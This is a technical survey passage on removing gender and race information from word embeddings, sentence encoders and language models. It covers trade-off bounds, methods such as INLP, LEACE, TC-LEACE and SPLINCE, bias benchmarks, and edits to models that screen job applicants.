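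Akbari and colleagues also checked whether a large network could learn the gender labels of its own training texts. Flexible networks can usually memorise their training data. Failure to do so is stronger evidence that gender has been removed than failure on new texts, because it implies that women's and men's embeddings overlap closely. By the end of Obliviator's run, a network with five hidden layers did little better than chance even on its training texts. But a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorise any finite set of distinct points, so researchers have to choose a degree of flexibility at which failure is informative.

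A statistical test of independence requires choosing a kernel but not a classifier. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large HSIC would be by chance. They did this on 20 separate samples of each size, with a threshold at which about one sample in 20 should fail even if race and embedding were independent. The table shows how many samples failed.

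| Tweets per sample | Mention data, unedited BERT | Mention data, autoencoder | Sentiment data, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 13 | 10 |

With 1,000 tweets, the edited embeddings look independent of race, but 5,000 are enough to show clearly that they still depend on it, though far less than before editing. An evaluation on a few thousand texts could easily miss leakage this small, and an attacker with several hundred thousand texts could exploit it.

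Even with a very large sample, a low HSIC would not show that gender is hidden, because HSIC mainly measures smooth relationships. Suppose an encoder gave each text a single number whose sixth decimal digit was even for women and odd for men. The two groups would appear thoroughly mixed, and HSIC with any ordinary kernel width would be close to 0, but anyone who knew the rule could identify every writer's gender. Akbari and colleagues point out that such an encoder only shuffles the groups together, and that erasing the attribute requires the groups to have the same distribution.

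Nonlinear erasure has no exact formula like that of LEACE. In theory, an HSIC of exactly 0 over all possible texts would mean independence, but training uses an approximation of HSIC on a finite sample and stops at some small positive value. Akbari and colleagues call a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure an open problem. Simai and colleagues state that their theorem describes embeddings that meet its conditions but does not show that training will produce one.

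How much this uncertainty matters depends on who might attack. A company that wants its own hiring model to ignore gender can test that model, and similar ones, on all the data it has. But once others have the embeddings, someone with more labelled texts might try an attack that the company could not have tested.

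## What removal costs when the attribute and the task are correlated

If most nurses are women, an embedding that reveals who is a nurse also reveals something about gender, even if it contains no other sign of it. Suppose a dataset has 100 biographies of women and 100 of men, and the task is to tell nurses from surgeons. 80 of the women and 20 of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. An attacker who knows only the occupations can guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, and will be correct for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%. Any embedding that shows the occupation perfectly therefore lets an attacker predict gender with at least 80% accuracy. Lowering that accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, requires making the embedding worse at the task.

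### A floor under the error rate

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much worse it has to become. For the nurses and surgeons, the proof goes as follows:

1. If the embedding is independent of gender, so is every prediction made from it. The classifier therefore calls the same share r of women and of men nurses.
2. Since 80% of the women are nurses, the classifier is wrong about at least |0.8 − r| of them. Likewise, it is wrong about at least |r − 0.2| of the men.
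3. Whatever r is, these two distances add up to at least 0.6.
4. The groups are equally large, so the average error is half the sum of the two error rates, or at least 30%.

No classifier can then label more than 70% of the people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label.

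The bound allows the errors to be split between the groups in different ways. With r = 0.5, both groups could have an error rate of 30%. With r = 0.2, the classifier could be right about every man and wrong about 60% of the women. With r = 0.8, it could be right about every woman and wrong about 60% of the men. If women made up 90% of the sample, the overall error rate in this last case would be only 6%, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group.

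Partial removal costs less. Zhao and Gordon show that the floor falls by the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of embeddings. With equal groups, a distance of d allows the best possible attacker an accuracy of a = (1 + d)/2. Putting this into the bound for the nurses and surgeons gives

average error ≥ 0.8 − a

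Occupation accuracy can thus be at most 20 points higher than the best attacker's accuracy on gender. If that attacker reaches 55%, occupation accuracy cannot exceed 75%. If it reaches 80%, the accuracy of predicting gender from occupation alone, the limit is 100% and no longer restricts occupation accuracy.

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on US census records from 1994, in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 0.197. They added up to 0.275 without an adversary, so the bound did not force any increase. A moderately weighted adversary reduced the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points and raised the sum of the error rates to 0.295. Ten times the weight raised the sum to 0.360 but narrowed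 the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points. The results are compatible with the bound, but most of the extra error came from weighting the adversary too heavily.

### How much other information can survive

Someone who publishes embeddings for general use may not know what tasks they will be used for. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how much of the original embedding's information an edited embedding can keep while revealing nothing about the attribute. The maximum is H(X | A), the uncertainty that remains about the original embedding X once the attribute A is known, as in the later proof by Simai and colleagues. An edit reaches this maximum if the edited embedding and the attribute together determine the original.

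The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings, that they outnumber the groups, and that no embedding occurs in more than one group. The last assumption means that the original embeddings identify everyone's gender with certainty. This is nearly true of BERT's embeddings of biographies, but not of most embeddings of tweets.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues then describe a case in which an edit can reach the ceiling. In this case, the groups have the same list of probabilities, though not necessarily for the same content. The example of nurses and surgeons meets this condition if the embeddings contain only gender and occupation, since women split 80 to 20 between the two occupations and men split 20 to 80. The table shows two ways to replace the four original embeddings with two new ones, a and b.

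| Biographies | Number | Edit that keeps the most information | Edit that favours the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | all to a | 60 to a, 20 to b |
| Female surgeons | 20 | all to b | all to a |
| Male nurses | 20 | all to b | all to b |
| Male surgeons | 80 | all to a | all to a |

An edit can keep as much information as possible about the original embedding and still keep none that the task needs. Both edits hide gender completely, because each puts 80 women and 80 men at a and 20 of each at b. The first keeps 0.72 bits of information about the original embedding, which is the maximum. But a now means "has the usual job for their gender", and half the people at a and half at b are nurses, so the edited embedding is useless for predicting occupations. The second edit keeps only 0.40 bits, but everyone at b is a nurse and 100 of the 160 people at a are surgeons. A classifier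 can therefore get 140 of the 200 people right, which is the 70% that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

If 80% of the women but 40% of the men were nurses, no one-to-one relabelling would make the groups look alike. In such cases, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues send some embeddings to one of several places at random, which still hides the attribute completely. They state that no edit can reach the ceiling here. That is true of edits that always send the same embedding to the same place, but a random edit can reach it. For example, an edit could give every biography two slots, one for a woman's occupation and one for a man's. For a woman, the first slot holds her real occupation and the second holds one drawn at random from the men's. For a man, the second slot holds his real occupation and the first holds one drawn at random from the women's. The pairs then have the same distribution in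 both groups, but anyone who knows the person's gender can read off the real occupation, so the edit reaches the ceiling. In the 80/20 case it keeps the same 0.72 bits as the first edit in the table, but a classifier can now get 66% of the occupations right.

In simulations with matching groups, the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reached the ceiling. INLP and LEACE kept much of the other information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but lost most of the other information. The method's advantage was smaller on real embeddings. It hid gender in GloVe vectors, and religion in OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, better than the others did, but it preserved about as much other information as FaRM and KRaM. The method requires the frequency of each embedding in each group, which one can only estimate roughly when the embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

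### When the attribute classifier learns the task

These limits apply even to the best possible edit. Actual methods can do much worse, because many train a classifier to predict the attribute and then remove whatever features it uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier may also use features of the task, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

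Suppose that the first number in each embedding reflects gender and the second occupation, and that people in unusual jobs for their gender have biographies with especially clear signs of gender. The first number alone separates women from men. But many classifiers also try to maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest embedding. A classifier that uses only the first number has a margin of 1. One that gives both numbers equal weight has a margin of √2, or 1.41, so training prefers it. INLP would then remove the direction (1, 1):

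| Biographies | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeons | 80 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeons | 20 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male nurses | 20 | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The edit makes female nurses and male surgeons identical, which hides their gender but also erases the difference between their occupations. For the other 40 people, both gender and occupation can still be predicted perfectly. Occupation accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, and an attacker can still predict gender with 60% accuracy. A second round of INLP would hide gender by deleting everything left in the representations.

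To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers trained only on texts that had the same value of the attribute. These classifiers could not have learned to use the attribute, so removing it should not harm them. One task was to detect mentions in PAN16 tweets, with gender as the attribute. Another was to predict sentiment in DIAL tweets, with race as the attribute. The third was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "no" and "never" as the attribute. They varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed, from 50% of the texts (no correlation) upwards. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, the two would agree 80% of the time.

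Whenever the attribute and the task were correlated at all, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task where sentence length was the attribute and the length and task labels agreed in 80% of cases, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, it relied more on length than it had before INLP.

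Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these experiments, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced INLP, retrained theirs after the removal. Retraining lets a classifier use whatever task information survives, so a developer who retrains would probably lose less than the collapse suggests.

Adversarial training has a related fault. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an encoder that keeps some of the attribute's features can have a lower combined loss than one that removes them all, because those features help with the task. An adversary may be equally accurate against both encoders. After adversarial training on the contradiction task, a classifier could still predict the attribute about as accurately as the task label alone would allow. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, if an attacker predicts gender with 80% accuracy, occupation may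 be the only remaining clue, or the embedding may still contain other signs of gender.

To tell these cases apart, Kumar and colleagues look at texts that go against the correlation, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses. They compare a model's accuracy on these texts with that of a classifier that does not use the attribute. By this measure, adversarial training reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on the attribute but did not eliminate it. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets.

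### Hiding gender overall or within each occupation

LEACE trains no attribute classifier, so it avoids the fault that Kumar and colleagues describe, but removing the attribute can still conflict with keeping information about the task. In November 2026, He and colleagues distinguished two kinds of linear guardedness. Overall guardedness requires women and men to have the same mean embedding. Guardedness within each task label requires female and male nurses to have the same mean embedding, and likewise female and male surgeons. He and colleagues prove that if the task and attribute are associated, an embedding cannot satisfy both requirements and still contain a linear signal for the task.

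Suppose a linear score averages n for nurses and m for surgeons, regardless of gender. The women's average is 0.8n + 0.2m and the men's is 0.2n + 0.8m, a difference of 0.6(n − m). Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so n = m and the score cannot distinguish nurses from surgeons.

A score that remains useful under overall guardedness has to offset the difference in occupations between men and women. Suppose that nurses score 1 point higher than surgeons of the same gender. If female surgeons average 0 and female nurses 1, male surgeons must average 0.6 and male nurses 1.6 for both genders to average 0.8. Men then score 0.6 points higher than women in the same occupation. The gap between female nurses and male surgeons, who make up most nurse-surgeon pairs, also shrinks to 0.4 points.

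He and colleagues measure the loss by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). They give a formula for bell-shaped scores with equal spread. Suppose the original score ranks a nurse above a surgeon 90% of the time, for every combination of genders. After the shift, the rate is still 90% for people of the same gender, but the score ranks a female nurse above a male surgeon only 70% of the time. It ranks a male nurse above a female surgeon 98% of the time, but such pairs are rare. Over all pairs, AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.77.

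The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasure. If an embedding is fully independent of gender, any score computed from it that helps predict occupation must depend on gender among people with the same occupation.

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which gives up overall guardedness and instead equalises the female and male means within each task label. It removes up to two directions, compared with one for LEACE. These are the differences between the female and male means for nurses and for surgeons. Fitting TC-LEACE requires texts labelled for both gender and occupation, but the same edit can then be applied to new embeddings without knowing either label.

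TC-LEACE is designed to leave gender predictable through its correlation with occupation. This suits a hospital that wants to share a diagnosis and nothing more, but not an employer who wants every prediction to be independent of gender.

He and colleagues experimented only on images, so their results do not show how well TC-LEACE works on text. Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC.

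| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of the loss that LEACE causes for a linear classifier. Neural networks lose little with either method. Neither method reliably hides the tube, since an attacker can still detect it among images with the same diagnosis.

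The third row illustrates a weakness in how researchers check for leakage. The attack after LEACE has an AUROC of only 0.804 for the tube, below the 0.886 from knowing the diagnosis alone, yet the last row shows that the embedding reveals more than the diagnosis. For the nurses and surgeons, knowing the occupation alone gives 0.8, and an attack that scores below this would likewise not prove that the embedding reveals only the occupation.

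He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. TC-LEACE helped mainly where the attributes were strongly associated. Over all pairs, it reduced the loss they had set out to test, but the reduction was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

### SPLINCE: protecting the covariance with the task

Holstege and colleagues' SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE) instead keeps overall guardedness while protecting the task signal as far as possible. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the embedding and the attribute zero, but it also leaves the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged. Of all linear edits that meet both conditions, it is the one that changes the embeddings least. It works unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

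In the example used for LEACE, the embeddings consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 1, and their covariance with gender is (0.4, 0.2). Suppose their covariance with the task label is (0.4, 0), so only the first number is linearly related to the task. LEACE changes this covariance to (0.2, −0.1), so a fixed classifier that uses the first number loses half of its input's covariance with the label. SPLINCE turns the embedding into (x₁ − 2x₂, 0), which reduces the covariance with gender to 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0 and keeps the covariance with the task at (0.4, 0). However, the expected squared change to the embedding is 5, twice that of LEACE.

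The theorem of He and colleagues applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE satisfies overall guardedness and keeps a linear task signal, it must leave some gender information among examples with the same task label when task and attribute are associated. SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same direction, so SPLINCE can do better than LEACE only when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty on large weights.

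Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on Bias in Bios. They trained BERT to recognise professors and gradually strengthened the association between being a professor and being male in the training sample, while keeping the two unrelated in the test sample. The stronger the association, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy. The result was similar when the task was to detect toxic comments and the attribute was the comment's language.

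The first case uses Llama language models, whose last layer takes a lot of compute to retrain. The goal was for the models to ignore stereotypes about professions but still respect the gender that a word factually denotes. The male-stereotype score is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", while the factual-maleness score is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds that the model continues a sentence with "he" instead of "she". A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

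| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove most of the influence of stereotypes and slightly reverse it. SPLINCE keeps more of the factual influence than LEACE, but preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. With SPLINCE, the factual influence grows by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and falls by almost a third in Llama 3.

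When the models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods did for two of the three models. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, and they report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

### How much of the cost comes from the labels

Akbari and colleagues instead call an observed trade-off "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and not necessarily evidence of an inherent link in the real world. Their reason is that Obliviator reduced occupation accuracy less on DeepSeek than on BERT.

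A mild loss on DeepSeek can be consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound, which holds for every embedding, if the classifier already made about as many errors as the bound requires. The bound limits how accurate a classifier can be after removal, not how much accuracy it loses. In the example of the nurses and surgeons, accuracy after removal can be at most 70%, so a classifier that was right 72% of the time has to lose only 2 points, while a perfect one has to lose 30. The bound also extends to the 28 occupations of Bias in Bios, with the difference between women's and men's mix of occupations in place of 0.6.

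One of Akbari and colleagues' experiments shows how large the other part of the loss in accuracy can be. Their most skewed sample of tweets had the same 80/20 proportions as the example, and an attacker could still predict race with 55% accuracy after the removal, so the ceiling on sentiment accuracy was at least 75%. Sentiment accuracy was already below that ceiling before the removal, at 72.4%, and fell to 57.8% afterward. The association between the labels does not make any of this loss unavoidable. The loss must come from the way the embeddings encode the two attributes, from the method, or from estimating the attributes' dependence on a skewed sample, which is the explanation Akbari and colleagues give.

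When both groups have the same base rate, removing the attribute does not have to reduce accuracy. The labels therefore don't explain why Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries typically lowered accuracy by two points on balanced tweets. If the attribute and the task label are correlated only in the training sample, removal can even improve accuracy on new texts, as Han and colleagues found for sentiment and race.

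The argument of Akbari and colleagues is limited, however, because a better model cannot raise the maximum accuracy possible after gender is removed. It may separate gender from occupation more cleanly, which reduces the avoidable loss, but as the model's accuracy before removal approaches 100%, more of the loss is unavoidable. In the 80/20 case, even an ideal model and an ideal eraser would misclassify 60 of the 200 people.

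## Removing attributes from sentence encoders and language models

Hard debiasing corrects one vector for each word in a vocabulary. This does not work for a language model such as BERT, which computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word. The vector for "nurse" may lean female in one sentence and hardly at all in another, and because the number of possible sentences is unlimited, the vectors cannot all be corrected in advance.

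BERT also computes its vectors in layers, and its larger version has 24 of them. Each layer computes a new vector for every word from the vectors of all the words in the sentence. If a program removes gender from one word's vector at one layer, later layers can bring it back from the other words. In "She is a nurse", for example, the next layer can combine the edited vector for "nurse" with the unedited one for "she".

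Later layers can also recover gender when it is encoded nonlinearly. In the square example, gender depends only on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. A layer that computes |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| outputs 2 for every woman's text and −2 for every man's, so a linear classifier on this output makes no mistakes.

Retraining a sentence encoder or language model from scratch on better text is rarely practical. Hall Maudslay and colleagues could retrain word2vec on gender-swapped text because training word vectors takes only a few hours on one machine. Training BERT, however, took hundreds of machines several weeks, according to *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020). Most researchers therefore edit a finished model's vectors or train the model a little further.

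### An association test for sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the words from WEAT into templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie", "Adam is there" and "This is a friend". The encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

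They tested seven encoders. The table gives effect sizes for four of them, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Association | Averaged GloVe vectors | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
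| Male and female names with career and family words | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The three language models appear much less biased than the averaged word vectors, but the test could be missing stereotypes. When May and colleagues ran the flower test on single words instead of sentences, none of the three models showed a significant association, even though English text surely links pleasant things with flowers more than with insects.

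Some results also contradict each other. Two of the tests measure whether male and female words differ in their association with the arts, as opposed to mathematics in one test and science in the other. The stereotype is much the same in both, so the results should be similar. For averaged GloVe vectors, both p-values were 0.00001. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 on the mathematics test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, it was 0.89 on the mathematics test and 0.0001 on the science test.

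Three other tests measure the same racial association with successively smaller sets of words. Smaller sets should make statistical significance harder to reach, but with ELMo the p-values fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

May and colleagues suggest two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning for an encoder than the researchers intended, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of sentence similarity in these models. In either case, the results may not hold for other words and sentences. They also stress that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

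A significant result is still informative, and researchers continue to use the test. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied it to two recent embedding models for matching people with jobs and skills, comparing male and female terms with engineering and arts. Both models showed significant stereotyped associations on both sets of tests. This is evidence that newer embeddings still contain gender stereotypes, but it does not show how much these stereotypes affect which candidates a matching program recommends.

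### SentenceDebias

Liang and colleagues adapted hard debiasing to sentences. Their method, SentenceDebias, works as follows:

1. List words that differ only in the attribute, such as man–woman or church–synagogue–mosque.
2. Find natural sentences that contain one of these words and copy each sentence with the counterpart in its place. "The boy is coding" thus gets the partner "The girl is coding".
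3. Run all the sentences through the encoder and find the bias subspace as Manzini and colleagues did for words, after subtracting from each vector the average of its pair or triple.
4. Subtract from every new sentence vector its component in that subspace.

The method leaves out equalising, the second step of hard debiasing, because nobody could find all the sentence pairs that would need it.

The principal component depends on which average the third step subtracts. Suppose that "he is coding" has the vector (1, 5), "she is coding" (−1, 5), "he is at the playground" (1, −5) and "she is at the playground" (−1, −5). Subtracting each pair's average leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the principal component is the first coordinate, which represents gender. Subtracting the average of all the "he" sentences from each "he" sentence, and likewise for "she", would leave (0, 5) and (0, −5), so the principal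 component would be the second coordinate, which represents topic. The paper's main formula describes this second version, probably by mistake, since the accompanying pseudocode has a different subscript on the average.

The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. SentenceDebias lowered BERT's average absolute SEAT effect size over six gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256. The variety of sentences helped, since using simple templates instead gave an average of 0.298. Debiasing BERT's word vectors one at a time and then averaging them gave 0.861, much worse than leaving BERT unchanged.

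Results differed between individual tests. The association of male and female names with career and family words went from 0.477 to −0.096. With words such as "man" and "woman" in place of names, it went from 0.108 to −0.437, so the method reversed a weak association and made it about four times as strong. Because SEAT results are so erratic, it is hard to tell how much of either change is real.

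SentenceDebias lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 92.7% to 89.1%, and its score at judging whether sentences are grammatical from 57.6 to 55.4. One possible reason is that SentenceDebias edits every sentence. Hard debiasing has a list of words to leave unchanged, but Liang and colleagues found no practical way to separate neutral sentences from ones like "She gave birth to me", which should keep their gender. They also had to find the subspace again whenever they trained BERT for a new task.

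### Training the bias out of every layer

SentenceDebias edits only the encoder's final output. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, instead trained the model further so that its layers would stop associating occupations with gender. In simplified form, training minimises

0.2 × Σ (v(a) · E(t))² + 0.8 × Σ ‖E(w) − E₀(w)‖²

E(t) is the vector of an occupation word or other stereotyped word in some sentence, and v(a) is the average vector of a gendered word such as "she". The first term pushes these two vectors towards a right angle. The second keeps the word vectors in sentences that contain gendered words close to their original values, E₀(w).

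The first term is stricter than neutrality requires. "Nurse" is neutral if it is equally similar to "he" and "she", but this term pushes both similarities to zero. It therefore also penalizes similarity that comes from what "he" and "she" have in common, such as usually referring to people.

Kaneko and Bollegala compared training on all layers with training on only the first or the last. BERT's SEAT score for names and careers, averaged over all its layers, was 0.44 after training on all layers, 0.52 after training on the first and 0.56 after training on the last, which supports the view that training on one layer is not enough.

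The loss in performance depended heavily on the model. BERT's average score on five language tasks fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but that of RoBERTa, a similar model, fell from 80.6 to 68.7. A control experiment suggests that the choice of words did not cause RoBERTa's drop. When Kaneko and Bollegala mixed the gendered and stereotyped words together and assigned them to the two roles at random, RoBERTa's score fell even further, to 66.5.

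The same control casts some doubt on the benefits. A model should judge that a sentence about a nurse buying a car, for example, neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a woman. The average probability BERT gave to this neutral answer rose from 82.3% to 87.8% after debiasing, but it also rose to 85.8% with the random assignment, so well over half of the improvement did not require matching occupations with gendered words.

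### Less bias or a worse language model?

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two of them, SentenceDebias and INLP, project the attribute out of the model's vectors. Two others, counterfactual data augmentation and dropout, train the model further on Wikipedia. Counterfactual data augmentation swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the training sentences. Dropout randomly switches off more of the network than usual, which is meant to disrupt unwanted associations.

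The fifth method, Self-Debias, leaves the model unchanged. It prompts the model to write discriminatory text and identifies which words become more likely. It then lowers the probability of those words when the model writes normally.

Besides SEAT, they used two benchmarks that test a model's predictions. StereoSet gives the model a sentence such as "Our housekeeper is …" with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the stereotyped ending a higher probability. CrowS-Pairs does the same with pairs of sentences that differ in a few words. The ideal score on both is 50%.

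A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so a method can improve the score just by damaging the model. Meade and colleagues therefore also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point in a text. Lower perplexity is better. The table shows the results for gender in GPT-2.

| Method | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
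|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 64.0% | 56.9% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4% | 57.6% | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8% | 56.1% | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1% | 56.1% | 65.5 |

SentenceDebias has by far the best StereoSet score, but it more than doubles perplexity, so some of the improvement may come from the model getting worse. Self-Debias improves the StereoSet score less but hardly raises perplexity. On BERT, SentenceDebias barely changes perplexity and lowers the StereoSet score by less than a point.

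The methods were less reliable for race and religion. INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3% to 68.0%. SentenceDebias took GPT-2's score for religion from 62.9% to 35.2%, so the model assigned a higher probability to the anti-stereotyped sentence about two times in three. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, which makes such swings more likely.

Meade and colleagues also trained the debiased models on a set of standard language tasks, and the average scores hardly changed. They suggest that the models relearn whatever the tasks require during this training. If so, the models might also relearn gender associations, and the task scores would not show it.

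SEAT detected no significant gender bias in the original GPT-2, although the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotype in 62.7% of the StereoSet examples. SEAT scores also vary between research groups. For the association of names with careers in the same version of BERT, Liang and colleagues report 0.48, Meade and colleagues 0.93, and Kaneko and Bollegala 1.04. These differences are as large as the effects of most debiasing methods, so SEAT scores are comparable only within a single study.

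All four models date from 2018 or 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for newer models. The problem with the benchmarks applies to models of any size, because choosing at random scores 50% regardless of the model.

### LEACE at every layer

Because LEACE changes the vectors so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a language model, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. The method fits an eraser to the vectors entering the first layer, applies it, runs the layer on the edited vectors, and then repeats these steps at each later layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model could fail, because edits at early layers change the vectors that reach later ones, whose erasers would then rely on the wrong means and covariances.

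INLP is unsuitable for this, according to *LEACE*, because it deletes so many dimensions at each layer that the model's output turns into gibberish.

Belrose and colleagues tested concept scrubbing by using it to remove part-of-speech information, with erasers fitted to about four million words and word pieces. The table shows how many bits the models need to encode each byte of new text; fewer bits mean better predictions. The last row is for a program that uses only how common each word or word piece is.

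| Erased at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Deleting the same number of random directions barely affects the models, so they depend on what LEACE and SAL remove. Both methods stop linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, but SAL damages the models much more than LEACE does. An experimenter who used only SAL would therefore overestimate how much the models rely on part of speech. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B performs worse than the program that uses only word frequencies, so erasing an attribute at every layer can ruin a model.

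Erasing gender should harm a language model less than erasing part of speech, since a model must distinguish nouns from verbs to write a grammatical sentence but does not need information about anyone's gender. Belrose and colleagues did not test this. Their gender experiment covers only BERT's last layer, and they call for tests of concept scrubbing on narrower concepts than part of speech. They also warn that a model scrubbed during training might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly, in a form LEACE cannot remove.

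Fitting an eraser at every word position also requires a label for every word. Words can be labeled by part of speech, but an applicant's race is a single label for the whole application.

### Editing models that screen job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed race and gender directions from language models while the models answered yes or no to whether an applicant should be interviewed. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

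With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the average racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, the gaps grew to as much as 11.6 points and favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text did not eliminate the gaps.

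When the models had to explain their decisions, a search found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even where the gaps were significant. An employer who read the explanations would therefore not have noticed the problem.

Editing a model requires access to its internal vectors, so Karvonen and Marks used four open models for this part. The procedure is:

1. Give the model short, artificial descriptions of decisions about people from the two groups, for example on hiring or credit. At each layer, average the vectors over all words for each group.
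2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Compute b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. While the model processes an application, move the vector v of every word at every layer to this midpoint: v′ = v − (u · v − b)u.

The edit covers race and gender at once. Ordinary projection would move every vector to 0 instead of the midpoint b, which can be a much bigger change. If the two groups' average positions are 10 and 12, a vector at 12 moves 12 units to reach 0 but only 1 to reach the midpoint. In early trials, moving vectors to 0 worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

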